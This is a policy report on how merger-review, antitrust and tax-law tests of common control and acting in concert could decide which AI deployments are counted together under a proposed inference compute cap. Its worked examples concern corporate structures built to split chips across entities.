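# Common Control and Acting in Concert as Tests for Counting AI Deployments Under an Inference Cap

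## Inference caps and the problem of related deployments

An inference cap is a legal limit on how much computation per second one AI system may use for inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs. Engineers measure the speed of computation in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. Each combination of a model, the chips it runs on and the operator it runs for is a deployment. A company may run the same model in four data centers, through three subsidiaries, for a thousand customers, so the cap has no definite meaning until the law settles which deployments count as one.

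Merger review, tax law and securities law have long faced the same difficulty with shares, profits and assets. Officials add up what related parties hold and compare the total with a single threshold. Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for applying those tests to inference, so any claim about how well they would fit has to rest on argument rather than precedent.

### Why cap the speed of a running system

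*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that compute thresholds in AI law have so far applied only to training. But a trained model does better on many tasks when it gets more compute at inference, because it can try an answer many times or reason longer before replying. A developer can therefore stay below a training threshold and use more inference compute to make up the difference in performance.

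The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gives pace as a further reason. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) estimates the computing speed a model needs to process text as fast as a person does. The original GPT-4 used about 560 trillion operations on each token (a short piece of text), and seven tokens a second roughly keeps up with human thought, which gives a few times 10^15 FLOP/s. An expanded version of the essay from 2025 adds a figure for o3, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. o3 probably used 10^21 to 10^22 operations on each puzzle in the ARC-AGI test. A competent person solves such a puzzle in 10 to 100 seconds, so o3 would have needed something like 10^20 FLOP/s to match that pace.

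Aguirre argues that human supervision fails when AI systems work far faster than people. He imagines a chief executive whose entire staff works a hundred times faster than the executive, and doubts that anyone in that position could keep up.

Aguirre's own estimates suggest that FLOP/s is a loose measure of pace. With 10^20 FLOP/s, an operator could run roughly 10,000 to 100,000 copies of the original GPT-4, each at about human speed, or a single o3 solving its puzzles at human speed. The figure also depends on efficiency. Aguirre cites an NVIDIA document that implies only 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s for a later model with performance comparable to GPT-4's. A cap at a fixed rate therefore limits the volume of work at least as much as its speed. This makes the counting rule more important, because an operator can easily divide a volume of work among several deployments.

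### Aguirre's limits and definitions

In 2025, Aguirre proposed specific numbers for the idea in *How to not build AGI*, the policy chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*. Governments would impose hard limits of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation that goes into any model output, including training, and 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate at which a system computes its outputs. They could adjust both limits. They would also require reports on every model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, at first as quarterly good-faith estimates and later as cryptographically attested figures attached to each output. Hardware would help enforce the law, since manufacturers can give a chip a fixed list of the other chips it may connect to, which caps the size of a cluster.

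Aguirre estimates in a footnote that 10^18 FLOP/s corresponds very roughly to 1,000 H100s, a widely used NVIDIA data-center chip. The cap is a hundred times higher, or about 100,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so a cluster at the cap would draw about 100. Aguirre's footnote also equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200s, which would put the cap at about 10,000 chips. Part of that gap may come from lower-precision arithmetic. A chip's speed can vary tenfold with the precision of the numbers it handles, so a statute would have to specify one precision.

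Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found only one other that bases a prohibition on FLOP/s. That proposal, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, sets the limit at 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s using the same conversion.

The accounting rules in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* start from what Aguirre calls the compute causal graph. For a given output of an AI model, this graph is the set of all digital computations whose results, had they been different, could have changed that output. It includes running the model, training it and preparing the data. If another AI model produced some of the input, the graph also includes the computations behind that input, and so on back to the point where a human made a significant change to the input. Whoever does the accounting should assume a connection unless there is a clear reason to rule it out.

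Output compute is the total computation in the graph. The inference compute rate is how fast that total grows between one output and the next:

rate = computation used to produce the next output ÷ time between the two outputs

Training computation cancels out of the rate because both outputs depend on the same training. If a system produces an output every two seconds and uses 10^20 operations for each, its rate is 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, half the cap. For a single network running steadily, the rate roughly equals the total speed of the cluster it runs on.

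These definitions count two computations together if both could have affected the same output. They don't refer to owners, so it doesn't matter who pays for the chips. In Aguirre's example of how a government might implement the limits, each company acting as a "custodian" of hardware reports the computation performed on it, but he gives no rule for adding one custodian's total to another's.

He is also inconsistent about what the cap applies to. In 2023 he proposed to cap inference on "a given neural network". The 2025 chapter refers in one place to an AI system made up of connected networks and other software, and in another to the outputs of AI models. His table of risk tiers prohibits any *model* that exceeds 10^20 FLOP/s. Read literally, the table might require a regulator to add up the computation of every copy of a popular model worldwide, including copies that strangers run for unrelated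 purposes. The causal definition would count those copies separately. It seems the better guide to what he intends, though a court would want the text to settle the question.

### One operation, several companies

This report applies Aguirre's definitions to a hypothetical case he does not discuss. A firm has 300,000 H100s, three times the cap, and wants to use them all for one research program. It sets up four subsidiaries and gives each 75,000 chips. Each subsidiary reports about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is within the cap.

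Whether the causal definition covers this arrangement depends on how the four subsidiaries work together. If one subsidiary's system feeds its results straight into the others, all the computation contributes to the same outputs and is counted together, regardless of corporate form. In this case the definition works better than any ownership test, because setting up another company doesn't change the count. But the firm could instead give each subsidiary a separate quarter of the problem and have its staff combine the answers at the end. Then no system's output influences another's, so there are four separate rates, none over the cap. Employees could also rewrite each result before passing it on and claim to have made a significant change.

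Even in the easy case, a regulator that receives separate, lawful-looking reports from four custodians has little reason to compare them unless it already knows that the companies are related. AI providers face a smaller version of this problem today. They set quotas per organization, user or key, as Ansari notes, and one known threat is a user who spreads queries over many false identities.

Common ownership would give the regulator a reason to investigate whether deployments are related. If the law counts too few deployments together, a firm can avoid the cap by setting up separate companies. But a rule that relies on ownership alone can count too many together and apply the cap to unrelated operations. It would, for example, treat a chat service with millions of separate conversations as one enormous system.

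Overcounting is a real risk. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an inventory in which the research group Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and traces 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. If a few large firms hold most of those 15.7 million, as seems likely, a rule that summed everything a company owns would put each of these firms far over a limit of 100,000 H100s on the day the rule took effect, whatever the chips were doing. The causal definition can also overcount, because if one company's system buys an answer from a rival's model, the rival's computation becomes part of the graph.

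### Control, affiliates and acting in concert

The legal terms for this predate computing and can be explained with a street market. Suppose the town limits each trader to two pitches. A baker owns a bread company and a cake company, and each takes two. The baker has *control* of both companies, meaning the power to direct them. Statutes define control by a share of votes, profits or assets, by contract rights, or by actual influence. Because the same person controls both companies, they are under *common control*, and each is an *affiliate* of the other. A parent company and its subsidiary are also affiliates. *Aggregation* means counting the companies' pitches together against the limit. If the market inspector does this, the baker has four pitches and is over the limit of two.

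Two fishmongers with separate businesses might agree to rent two pitches each, side by side, and to sell one catch from one till. Neither controls the other, but they are *acting in concert*, which means they are independent parties cooperating under a formal or informal agreement. The law therefore treats them as one. Two florists who each rent two pitches without discussing it are not acting in concert, so they are counted separately.

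The firm's four subsidiaries are under common control, while two independent AI laboratories that agreed to divide a project between their clusters would be acting in concert.

### Has the law already solved this?

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) encounter the same problem in a different scheme. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, they argue that frontier AI law should apply to companies based on their characteristics, and their sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They do not propose an inference cap, and much of their paper argues against using compute thresholds to trigger regulation. But a spending threshold also invites splitting, because a developer could divide its research budget among new companies so that none of them reaches the threshold.

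They reply that the law already has techniques for dealing with such mischief, and they name four. In veil piercing, a court disregards a company's separate legal existence and makes its owner liable for its debts. In substantive consolidation, a bankruptcy court pools the assets and debts of several companies. Labor law has the integrated-enterprise test, which treats nominally separate businesses as a single employer if they share ownership and management, run interrelated operations and handle labor relations centrally. Banking law has tests of common control. Under the US statute, a company controls a bank if it holds at least 25% of a class of voting shares, controls the election of most of the directors, or is found by the regulator to have a controlling influence.

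Veil piercing and consolidation are less useful here than their place on this list suggests. One of the cases that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite for veil piercing, *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), concerned a man who had divided a taxi fleet among ten companies with two cabs each. This is almost exactly the splitting problem, and New York's highest court held that the complaint, as drafted, did not make out a case against him personally. Their example of substantive consolidation is *In re Owens Corning* (2005), in which a federal appeals court refused to consolidate. Courts treat companies as separate by default and are reluctant to do otherwise. When they do, it is usually after the harm has occurred, but an operator under an inference cap has to know whether its deployments will be counted together before it switches the chips on.

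The labor and banking tests look more useful, because regulators apply them to decide who falls under a rule. In the 1965 labor case that the paper cites, the US Supreme Court treated a group of commonly owned radio stations as one employer, and their combined receipts brought them within the labor board's jurisdiction. A rule that summed the FLOP/s of four subsidiaries would work in much the same way.

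Ball and Ramakrishnan add that there are so few frontier companies that bad-faith evasion would be obvious. That is persuasive for four shell companies created the week after a cap takes effect. It helps less when nobody is acting in bad faith, as when a cloud business and an AI laboratory have had the same parent for years and run unrelated systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to entities "or related entities acting in concert", but they do not define "related" or "acting in concert". This vagueness matters less in their scheme than it would under an inference cap. If a spending law wrongly groups a subsidiary with its parent, the subsidiary may have to make some extra disclosures. The same mistake under an inference cap would force it to turn off chips it was entitled to run.

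## Merger review: finding the ultimate parent and summing what it controls

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires the parties to a large merger or acquisition to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the US Department of Justice, then wait before completing the deal while the agencies decide whether to challenge it. The size of a deal depends on how much of the target the buyer will hold afterwards, so a buyer could stay under the filing threshold by splitting the purchase among its subsidiaries if each one counted alone. The FTC's rules therefore require the parties to identify the buyer before adding up what it holds.

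### Control at 50%

The Code of Federal Regulations' *16 C.F.R. § 801.1 Definitions* defines control almost entirely by numerical thresholds. Anyone who holds 50% or more of a company's voting securities controls it, as does anyone with a contractual power, exercisable now, to name half or more of its directors, even without owning shares. For partnerships, limited liability companies (LLCs) and other unincorporated entities, control belongs to whoever has a right to at least half of the profits, or to at least half of the assets if the entity dissolves. *Merger Control 2026*, a guide for practitioners by Justus, Dunlop and colleagues (2026), still starts from the same 50% threshold.

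An entity can have two controllers because exactly half is enough. In one of the official examples, one partner controls a partnership because it has a right to half of the profits. Another partner gets only 40% of the profits but also has control, because it would receive 75% of the assets on dissolution. The first partner also runs the business, but that doesn't affect the result.

Under the 1987 wording of the rule, a person could also control an unincorporated entity through the power to appoint half of the people who did a director's job there. By 2005 the FTC had confined that test to corporations and certain trusts. A foundation that picks every manager of an LLC but has no claim to half of its profits or assets therefore does not now control it for HSR purposes.

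To find the *ultimate parent*, an official applies these tests upward from any entity until reaching one that no other entity controls. The ultimate parent can be a human being, so someone who owns half of each of two otherwise unrelated corporations is the ultimate parent of both. A government cannot be an ultimate parent because it is not an "entity" under the rules, so if a foreign state controls two corporations, each counts as its own ultimate parent. An ultimate parent and everything below it make up one "person", which holds whatever any of its members holds.

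### A worked chain

We can apply the same steps to chips instead of shares. Suppose an AI company called Alder owns 70% of Birch, and Birch owns 50% of Cedar. Quarry, an unrelated company, owns the other half of Cedar. Birch also owns 30% of Elm, whose other shareholders are all small. Each company runs its own NVIDIA H100s, and the cap is 100,000 H100s, roughly the level Aguirre proposed.

| Company | H100s it runs | Counted for Alder | Counted for Quarry |
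|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Birch | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0 |
| Cedar | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Quarry | 60,000 | 0 | 60,000 |
| Elm | 80,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 260,000 | 120,000 | 110,000 |

Birch controls Cedar with exactly half of its shares, and Alder controls Birch, so Alder is an ultimate parent of Cedar. Quarry is Cedar's other ultimate parent. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) gives a similar example in which a venture owned equally by two corporations buys a third company, and both owners count as buyers. Elm is its own ultimate parent because Birch's 30% stake does not give Birch control.

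Alder's financial interest in Cedar is only 35% (70% of 50%), yet all of Cedar's chips count toward Alder's total. A proportional rule would give Alder 95,300 chips, including a share of Elm's, and Quarry 85,000, so neither would be over the cap. A good argument for counting Cedar in full is that whoever can tell Cedar what to run can do so for all 50,000 chips. The argument is weaker for an equal venture, where each owner needs the other's consent.

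In merger review, the only consequence of having two ultimate parents is that both may have to file, but under a cap someone has to switch off chips. If Cedar switches off 20,000 chips, both parents comply. If Alder instead switches off 20,000 of its own, Quarry is still 10,000 over the cap. The 50% test gives a regulator no basis for choosing who should make the cut.

### Funds that nobody controls

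The control test can fail to group investment funds that share a manager. These funds are commonly partnerships with many investors. If no investor has a right to half of a fund's profits or assets, the fund is its own ultimate parent, even if one manager makes every decision for it and for a dozen others. The FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (2020) describes how one fund could buy a company without telling the agencies that a second fund, under the same manager, already owned a competitor. It also describes newly formed funds that submitted largely blank forms because they owned nothing yet.

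In 2011 the FTC responded by adding the term *associate*. The *Decision Tree for Identifying Associates* defines an associate as an entity outside the buyer's chain of control that manages the buyer's operations or investments, is managed by the buyer, or has the same manager. A fund that files must identify the other funds its manager runs and disclose some of their holdings. At first it had to disclose only holdings in companies that shared the target's industry code, but the FTC later found that competitors sometimes use different codes, particularly in technology.

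The bigger limitation was that associates' holdings did not count toward the filing threshold. Suppose a manager directs three funds to each buy 2% of a company for $40 million. Each purchase is below the statute's $50 million threshold, which the FTC adjusts every year, so nobody has to file, even though the funds together hold 6%, worth $120 million.

In December 2020 the FTC proposed to add associates to the definition of "person", which would have produced one filing for the whole 6%. It acknowledged that some buyers would have to file more often, but thought the burden would be manageable because funds already had to look into their associates' holdings. Some buyers would save money. For example, three funds that each bought 7% of a company for $200 million had to make three filings at $125,000 each, but under the proposal they would make only one.

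MFA (2021), a trade association for investment funds, called the aggregation proposal unworkable and asked the FTC to delete it. The criticism seems overstated, because the rules already required something similar of banks. A bank that administers several collective investment funds must add their holdings together whenever it makes an acquisition, for itself or for one of the funds. Index funds are a harder case because their managers buy whatever is in the index, so a common manager is weak evidence of a common plan. The FTC itself asked whether to treat them differently.

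The proposal seems never to have taken effect. A table of HSR rulemakings since 1976 in A&O Shearman's *The HSR rollercoaster* includes the 2011 amendments but not this proposal. In the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), the agencies were still asking how often investors take significant stakes in one company through different vehicles. The FTC has said it expects to propose new rules by the end of 2026.

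An AI developer could end up with the same structure for ordinary financial reasons. Suppose outside investors pay for the four clusters of the firm with 300,000 H100s through four separate LLCs, and no investor has a right to half of any LLC's profits or assets. The firm runs all four clusters under management contracts. Under the HSR control test, there are four ultimate parents with 75,000 chips each, all within the cap. The associate definition would reveal the common manager, and the 2020 proposal would have added the four clusters together. For an inference cap, the manager is probably the more important link, since investors in a data center don't usually choose what runs on it.

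### Structures built to avoid a filing

The FTC's Rule 801.90 can reach deals that the definitions miss. Under the rule, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010), the agencies disregard any device that parties use for the purpose of avoiding a filing and apply the act to the substance of the deal. The law firm HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) reviews the few enforcement cases.

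The case closest to the splitting problem began in 1987, when the British construction company Beazer wanted to buy Koppers, an American chemical and construction company. Beazer bought $14.8 million of Koppers shares, just under the $15 million threshold of the time, and formed a partnership with two financial institutions. No partner had half, so nobody controlled the partnership, and it was too small to have to file because it was a new entity with no balance sheet. The partnership then bought more Koppers shares, enough to exceed the threshold. In January 1989 Beazer bought the two institutions' shares on terms it had negotiated in advance. The agencies sued in August 1992, nearly five years after the first purchases, and Beazer settled for $760,000.

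In 2016 Toshiba needed the money from selling its medical business before its financial year ended on March 31, which left no time for merger review. Canon paid $6.1 billion for one nonvoting share and a set of options, while a special-purpose company bought the voting shares for a nominal sum. Canon had no votes until it exercised the options that December, after the agencies had cleared the deal. In 2019 each company agreed to pay $2.5 million, together less than 0.1% of the price.

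After that case, FTC staff reduced the rule to one test, whether the benefit that motivated the structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba had a legitimate reason to want its money quickly, but it got it quickly only because Canon filed late. A structure that saves tax and happens to make a filing unnecessary would be acceptable.

HSF Kramer thinks this is too simple, because parties may lawfully price a deal just below the threshold even if their express purpose is to avoid a filing. The firm also gives the example of two companies that form an LLC, take 49% each and give 2% to an unrelated third party so that nobody has half. It argues that the agencies should have no claim if the third party really keeps its 2%, but would have one if the parties had an understanding that the 2% would later go to the two main owners.

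The first of these points carries over easily to an inference cap, since a developer that stops at 99,000 chips because the limit is 100,000 has done what the cap is meant to achieve. The LLC example is more troubling. A cluster that two developers own equally counts for both, but it counts for neither if they give 2% to a bystander, even though they have practically the same use of the machines. Asking the FTC staff's question works better here, provided that the regulator can show why the 2% stake exists.

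HSF Kramer was writing about NVIDIA's deal with Groq, which designs chips for inference. In December 2025 NVIDIA paid $20 billion for a nonexclusive license to Groq's technology and hired its chief executive and core engineers. The companies did not file, because the FTC's premerger office has long held that a nonexclusive license is not an asset. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal suggested in March 2026 that NVIDIA might have structured the deal to avoid review. HSF Kramer replies that the deal had economic substance and that Groq remains in business, free to license its technology to others. Whether or not the deal fell under Rule 801.90, it gave NVIDIA much of Groq's technology and expertise without a change of control. Groq still runs its own cloud inference service, and an ownership test would count its chips separately from NVIDIA's.

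A&O Shearman notes that the agencies have rarely invoked the rule, and suggests that a catch-all is hard to apply without becoming arbitrary. A similar rule would be useful against the occasional sham under an inference cap, but it would be too slow and unpredictable for everyday counting.

### Decisive influence in the European Union

The EU makes the definition of control itself more flexible, with no fixed percentage. Under Article 3 of the EU Merger Regulation (Council of the European Union, *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004*, 2004), control means the possibility of exercising decisive influence over a business through rights, contracts or any other means. Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria (2026) explain in *Merger Control 2026* that officials must consider all the facts, including rights outside any contract. A shareholder with 40% may have sole control if the other shares are so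 widely scattered that it can expect to win every vote.

Under an older European Commission notice, available on the legal database Lexploria, economic dependence can also create control. In exceptional cases, a supplier or lender can gain *de facto control*, meaning control in practice without a majority stake, if very important long-term supply agreements or credits are combined with structural links such as shares. This holds even if the supplier or lender never uses its influence. Merger authorities have had to consider such dependence in partnerships between AI developers and large technology companies.

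Companies have *joint control* of a business when each can block its strategic decisions, such as its budget or choice of senior managers, so they have to agree. This usually happens when they own the business equally, but a minority shareholder with a veto can also have joint control. If Birch could veto Elm's budget, its 30% stake might give it joint control under EU merger rules but not control under US rules.

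When the Commission adds up turnover to see whether a deal is large enough to review, it uses a method closer to the American one. Article 5(4) includes the turnover of a firm's subsidiaries, its parents and its parents' other subsidiaries. The usual link is more than half of the capital, votes or board seats, but a right to manage another company's affairs is also enough, which could cover the four clusters under one management contract. Sales within the group do not count, as Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria note in *Merger Control 2025* (2025). A cap would need a similar exclusion. If one subsidiary hosts the chips and another runs a model on them, both may report the same FLOP/s, which the group's total should include only once.

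The Commission's practice is to divide the turnover of a venture with an outside partner equally among the companies that jointly control it. In the worked chain, the same rule would add 25,000 of Cedar's chips each to Alder's and Quarry's totals, bringing them to 95,000 and 85,000, both within the cap. This avoids counting Cedar twice, but it would be a dangerous rule to copy. Two developers with no other chips could put 200,000 into one equally owned cluster, and each would be counted as having only 100,000. The cluster could run a single system at twice the limit without either parent being in breach. An equal split makes sense for turnover, which measures the size of each firm, but not for a cap that limits what one system can do.

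### Independent centers of decision-making

US courts have also had to decide when several companies count as one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement needs at least two parties. In *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary, Regal Tube, had tried to obstruct a new competitor founded by a former Regal executive, and a jury found that they had conspired. The Supreme Court reversed because the two had a complete unity of interest and so could not conspire with each other. It did not decide whether a parent can conspire with a subsidiary it only partly owns.

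*American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010) concerned separate owners who acted through one company. The league's 32 teams licensed their logos through a joint venture, NFL Properties, which gave Reebok an exclusive license for headwear. American Needle, a manufacturer that lost its license as a result, sued. The league argued that it was a single entity when it licensed the logos. The Court unanimously disagreed. It asked whether the arrangement joined separate economic actors and so deprived the market of "independent centers of decisionmaking". The teams were such centers because each owned its trademarks and could have competed to license them. The Court held only that Section 1 applied to the exclusive license, and did not decide whether the license was illegal.

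With 32 owners, no team came close to a 50% share of NFL Properties, so an HSR analysis would have found no team in control. The Court learned more by considering who made the decisions about one activity. That approach would suit AI laboratories that share a cluster but otherwise compete. It would be less useful for a company that owns a chat service and a drug-discovery laboratory, because under *Copperweld* the two subsidiaries would count as one decision-maker even if their models never exchanged any data.

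An inference cap would also reverse the incentives. In both antitrust cases, the defendants wanted to be treated as a single entity because that would have ended the conspiracy claim. Operators under a cap would usually want to be counted as several. A group that had told an antitrust court that its companies share one set of interests would find it awkward to tell a compute regulator that they decide independently.

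### Using the parent to count deployments

An inference regulator could borrow the search for the ultimate parent almost unchanged. Before switching on a chip, an operator can usually tell from its share register and contracts which parent's total the chip counts toward. The regulator also gets a named party that can make the companies below it comply. If the firm with 300,000 chips had four ordinary subsidiaries, their parent would have to list all the chips in one report.

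An inference cap would have to omit the rule that exempts governments, because otherwise a state could divide a single AI program among several companies it owns, and each would have its own allowance.

Timing is harder. An HSR filing describes one deal, and the agencies mainly need to know who will control what when it closes, but chip use can change by the hour. A duty to report changes of ownership would keep the list of parents up to date, but it would miss capacity that a firm only rents. The EU test has the same weakness. Article 3 covers only changes of control on a lasting basis, a condition already in the Commission's 2002 proposal, which EU Monitor reproduces in *Legal provisions of COM(2002)711*. A developer that rented a rival's whole cluster for a weekend would not gain control under Article 3, though it could run one very large system during that time.

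Even with perfect information about ownership, the total number of chips a group controls might not show how fast a system it can run. Merger officials can add related companies' stakes in one target because three holdings of 2% make 6% of that company, whoever bought them. Chips add up to a faster system only if they work on the same task. If Alder uses its 40,000 chips to answer customers' questions and Birch uses its 30,000 to model proteins, the group has 70,000 chips but no system that runs at their combined speed. Quarry and Elm, which have no common parent, could connect their clusters and run one model on 140,000 chips.

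Aguirre's causal definition could settle whether to add Birch's chips to Alder's, but only with records of what passed between their systems. The law could require Alder, as the ultimate parent, to produce those records for the whole group, but Quarry and Elm have no parent that could be given that duty.

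## Tax groups: one allowance shared among related companies

Merger officials add up what related companies hold to decide whether someone has to file a form. For some tax benefits, US law goes further and gives a group of related companies a single allowance to divide among themselves. An inference cap could likewise give the group a single allowance of computing speed to divide.

### Filing together or sharing a limit

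US tax law groups related corporations in two main ways. Under Section 1504 of the Internal Revenue Code, a parent and its subsidiaries can choose to file one consolidated return if members of the group own at least 80% of each subsidiary's votes and at least 80% of its value. One advantage, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Defining an Affiliated Group*, is that they can set one company's losses against another's profits.

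Section 1563 defines a *controlled group* of corporations, and section 1561 limits the group to one allowance that each company could otherwise claim separately. Both sections apply whether or not the companies consent.

The compulsory rules are the closer model for an inference cap, because no firm would volunteer to have its chips counted together. The firm with 300,000 H100s, for example, would decline to consolidate its four subsidiaries so that each kept its own limit. Congress also wrote the controlled-group rules to stop companies from splitting up to multiply an allowance, and a cap would create the same incentive to split.

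### How firms multiplied an exemption

In the late 1960s, US corporations paid tax at 22% on their first $25,000 of income and 48% on the rest. Congress meant the lower rate, known as the surtax exemption, to help small businesses. It saved a company up to $6,500 a year (26% of $25,000), and a large business could multiply that saving by splitting into many corporations.

Before 1964, whether a business could keep its extra exemptions depended on its reasons for having several companies. The Revenue Act of 1964 introduced a mechanical test of ownership but gave controlled groups a choice. They could share one exemption, or keep them all and pay an extra 6% on the first $25,000 of each company's income. After this penalty of at most $1,500 per company, a separate exemption was still worth up to $5,000.

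About 104,000 corporations, three-fifths of those in controlled groups, chose to pay rather than share one allowance, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Tax Reform Studies and Proposals* (1969). Most of the others seem to have lost little by sharing, because they belonged to small groups whose combined income was near $25,000.

The Treasury also followed up on 55 large groups that had averaged 115 exemptions each in 1963, including retail chains, lenders, beauty salons and a fleet of taxicabs. Only five groups agreed to share one exemption. Thirty-nine paid the penalty, and they averaged 147 companies each by 1964. Another group, a parent with 516 wholly owned subsidiaries, claimed multiple exemptions. If every company in that group earned $25,000, the group saved $2.58 million a year, or 42% of the tax that a single corporation would have paid.

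This experience is a reason not to let AI companies buy extra inference allowances for a fee. A firm will pay whenever the allowance is worth more to it than the fee, so the fee would raise money without limiting the size of any system.

The Treasury put the annual cost of multiple exemptions at $235 million and proposed to allow one per group. Under its proposal, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Summary of Treasury Department Tax Reform Studies and Proposals* (1969), the maximum per group would fall from 500 exemptions in the first year to 250, 100, 50, 25, 10, 5 and finally one. Congress instead let one company in each group keep its full exemption from 1970 to 1974 while the others' exemptions shrank, as set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limitations on additional benefits for members of controlled groups*. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *General Explanation of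 the Tax Reform Act of 1969* (1970) records that each group had only one exemption for tax years beginning after 1974.

An inference cap might also need a transition, because some firms would start far above it. A falling ceiling like the Treasury's would affect the largest operators first, but it would have to start much lower than 500 allowances. At 100,000 H100s each, 500 allowances would total 50 million chips, more than twice the number of frontier AI chips that Epoch AI estimates exist.

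Little of the original benefit is left. In 1978 Congress replaced the surtax exemption with graduated rates, whose brackets each group had to share, and in 2017 it replaced those rates with a flat corporate rate. Section 1561 of the Internal Revenue Code now limits only the accumulated earnings credit. This credit lets a corporation retain some profit without incurring the penalty tax on companies that accumulate earnings to help their shareholders avoid tax on dividends. Members of a controlled group share one credit amount of $250,000, or $150,000 if any member is a service company in certain fields, such as law or health.

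The definition of a controlled group now matters more than the allowance because other laws use the definition too. For certain job credits, for example, all of a group's employees are treated as working for one employer, according to a document on Tax Notes.

### Who belongs to a controlled group

Section 1563 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Definitions and special rules*, describes two basic kinds of group. One is the *parent-subsidiary group*, which consists of one or more chains of corporations under a common parent. Other members of the group must own at least 80% of each corporation below the parent. The parent itself must own at least 80% of at least one of them, excluding from the calculation any stock that the other subsidiaries own directly. The 80% can be of either votes or value, whereas consolidation requires 80% of both.

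A *brother-sister group* is two or more corporations linked by common owners rather than a parent company. The same five or fewer individuals, estates or trusts must own more than 50% of the votes or value of each corporation. Each owner's stock counts only up to the smallest percentage that owner holds in any of the corporations. If the parent of a chain also belongs to a brother-sister group, the Code treats the chain and the brother-sister group as one group.

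To find the identical ownership, take the smallest stake that each person has in any of the companies, then add those stakes together. Suppose Ana and Ben own two companies, X and Y:

| Owner | Share of X | Share of Y | Identical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Ben | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 70% |

The total of 70% is above the 50% line, so X and Y are a controlled group. If Ana instead owned 80% of X and 20% of Y, and Ben owned the rest of each, their identical ownership would be 20 + 20 = 40%. X and Y would then be separate, even though the same two people still owned both companies entirely. This is reasonable if Ana runs X and Ben runs Y, since neither can direct both companies alone.

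The brother-sister test catches a structure that the search for an ultimate parent can miss. Suppose three founders each own a third of two AI companies, and each company runs 80,000 H100s. Nobody owns half of either company, so under the merger rules each company is its own ultimate parent and is within a cap of 100,000. The founders' identical ownership is 100%, so the tax test would treat the companies as one group with 160,000 chips. It would also group them if the three were passive investors who left each company to its own managers, even though the two sets of chips might then be unrelated.

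### Stock that belongs to someone else

Someone can effectively own more of a company than the share register shows. Section 1563 therefore uses *attribution*, which treats what one person owns as owned by another.

Anyone with an option to buy stock is treated as already owning it. A parent that owns 60% of a company and has an option on another 25% is treated as owning 85%, enough to bring the company into its group. Under a rule like this, Canon would have counted as the owner of Toshiba's medical business from the day it acquired the options.

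A partner with at least 5% of a partnership's capital or profits is treated as owning a share of any stock the partnership holds. That share equals the partner's percentage of capital or of profits, whichever is larger. If Ana is entitled to 40% of the profits of a partnership that owns all of company X, and to no more than 40% of its capital, she is treated as owning 40% of X. Similar rules apply to beneficiaries of estates and trusts and, in the brother-sister test, to shareholders with at least 5% of a corporation's value.

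The brother-sister test also includes the family rules. People generally count as owning their spouse's stock. The exception is someone who owns none of the company directly and has no part in running it, provided that the company's income is not mainly passive and the spouse is free to sell the stock. Parents and their children under 21 count as owning each other's stock. Adults count as owning the stock of their parents, grandparents, grandchildren or adult children only if they already have more than half of the company. Stock attributed from one relative to another is not attributed again to a third. If Ben counts as owning his wife's shares, his father does not count as owning them through Ben.

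The Code also ignores some stock that others nominally own. If a parent owns 70% of a subsidiary and the parent's officers own the other 30%, the officers' stock is excluded and the parent is treated as owning the whole subsidiary. Employees' stock can also be excluded if the parent restricts their right to sell it. In *Crow-Burlingame Co. v. Commissioner* (1976), the U.S. Tax Court quoted an earlier appeals decision about a parent that could force employees to sell such shares by dismissing anyone who used them against its wishes. The appeals court saw little difference between this power and a direct restriction on the stock.

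For an inference cap, options and partnerships would probably matter more than family ties, since families rarely own clusters this large. All of these rules have the practical advantage that a regulator can apply them without proving that anyone intends to cooperate.

### Fertilizer and popcorn

Arthur Vogel owned 77.49% of Vogel Fertilizer, and Richard Crain, who was not related to him, owned the other 22.51%. Vogel also had 87.5% of the votes and more than 90% of the value of Vogel Popcorn, in which Crain owned nothing. During the tax years in dispute, 1973 to 1975, the brother-sister test required the five or fewer owners to hold at least 80% of each company, in addition to requiring more than 50% identical ownership.

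Vogel's own stake in the fertilizer company was just short of 80%. A Treasury regulation let the tax authorities add Crain's shares, since it allowed different members of the five to make up the 80% in different companies. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the regulation by seven votes to two in *United States v. Vogel Fertilizer Co.* (1982). It held that a person's stock counts toward the 80% only if that person owns stock in every company in the group, because Congress was targeting companies with the same owners, not just companies with few owners.

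The government objected that a single share could then decide the outcome. If Crain had bought one share of the popcorn company, the two companies would have become a group. The majority accepted this as a consequence of using a mechanical test, which always has a sharp line somewhere. It added that a person with even one share in each company knows that both exist, so the rule cannot surprise that person. The two dissenters found the statute ambiguous and would have deferred to the tax authorities.

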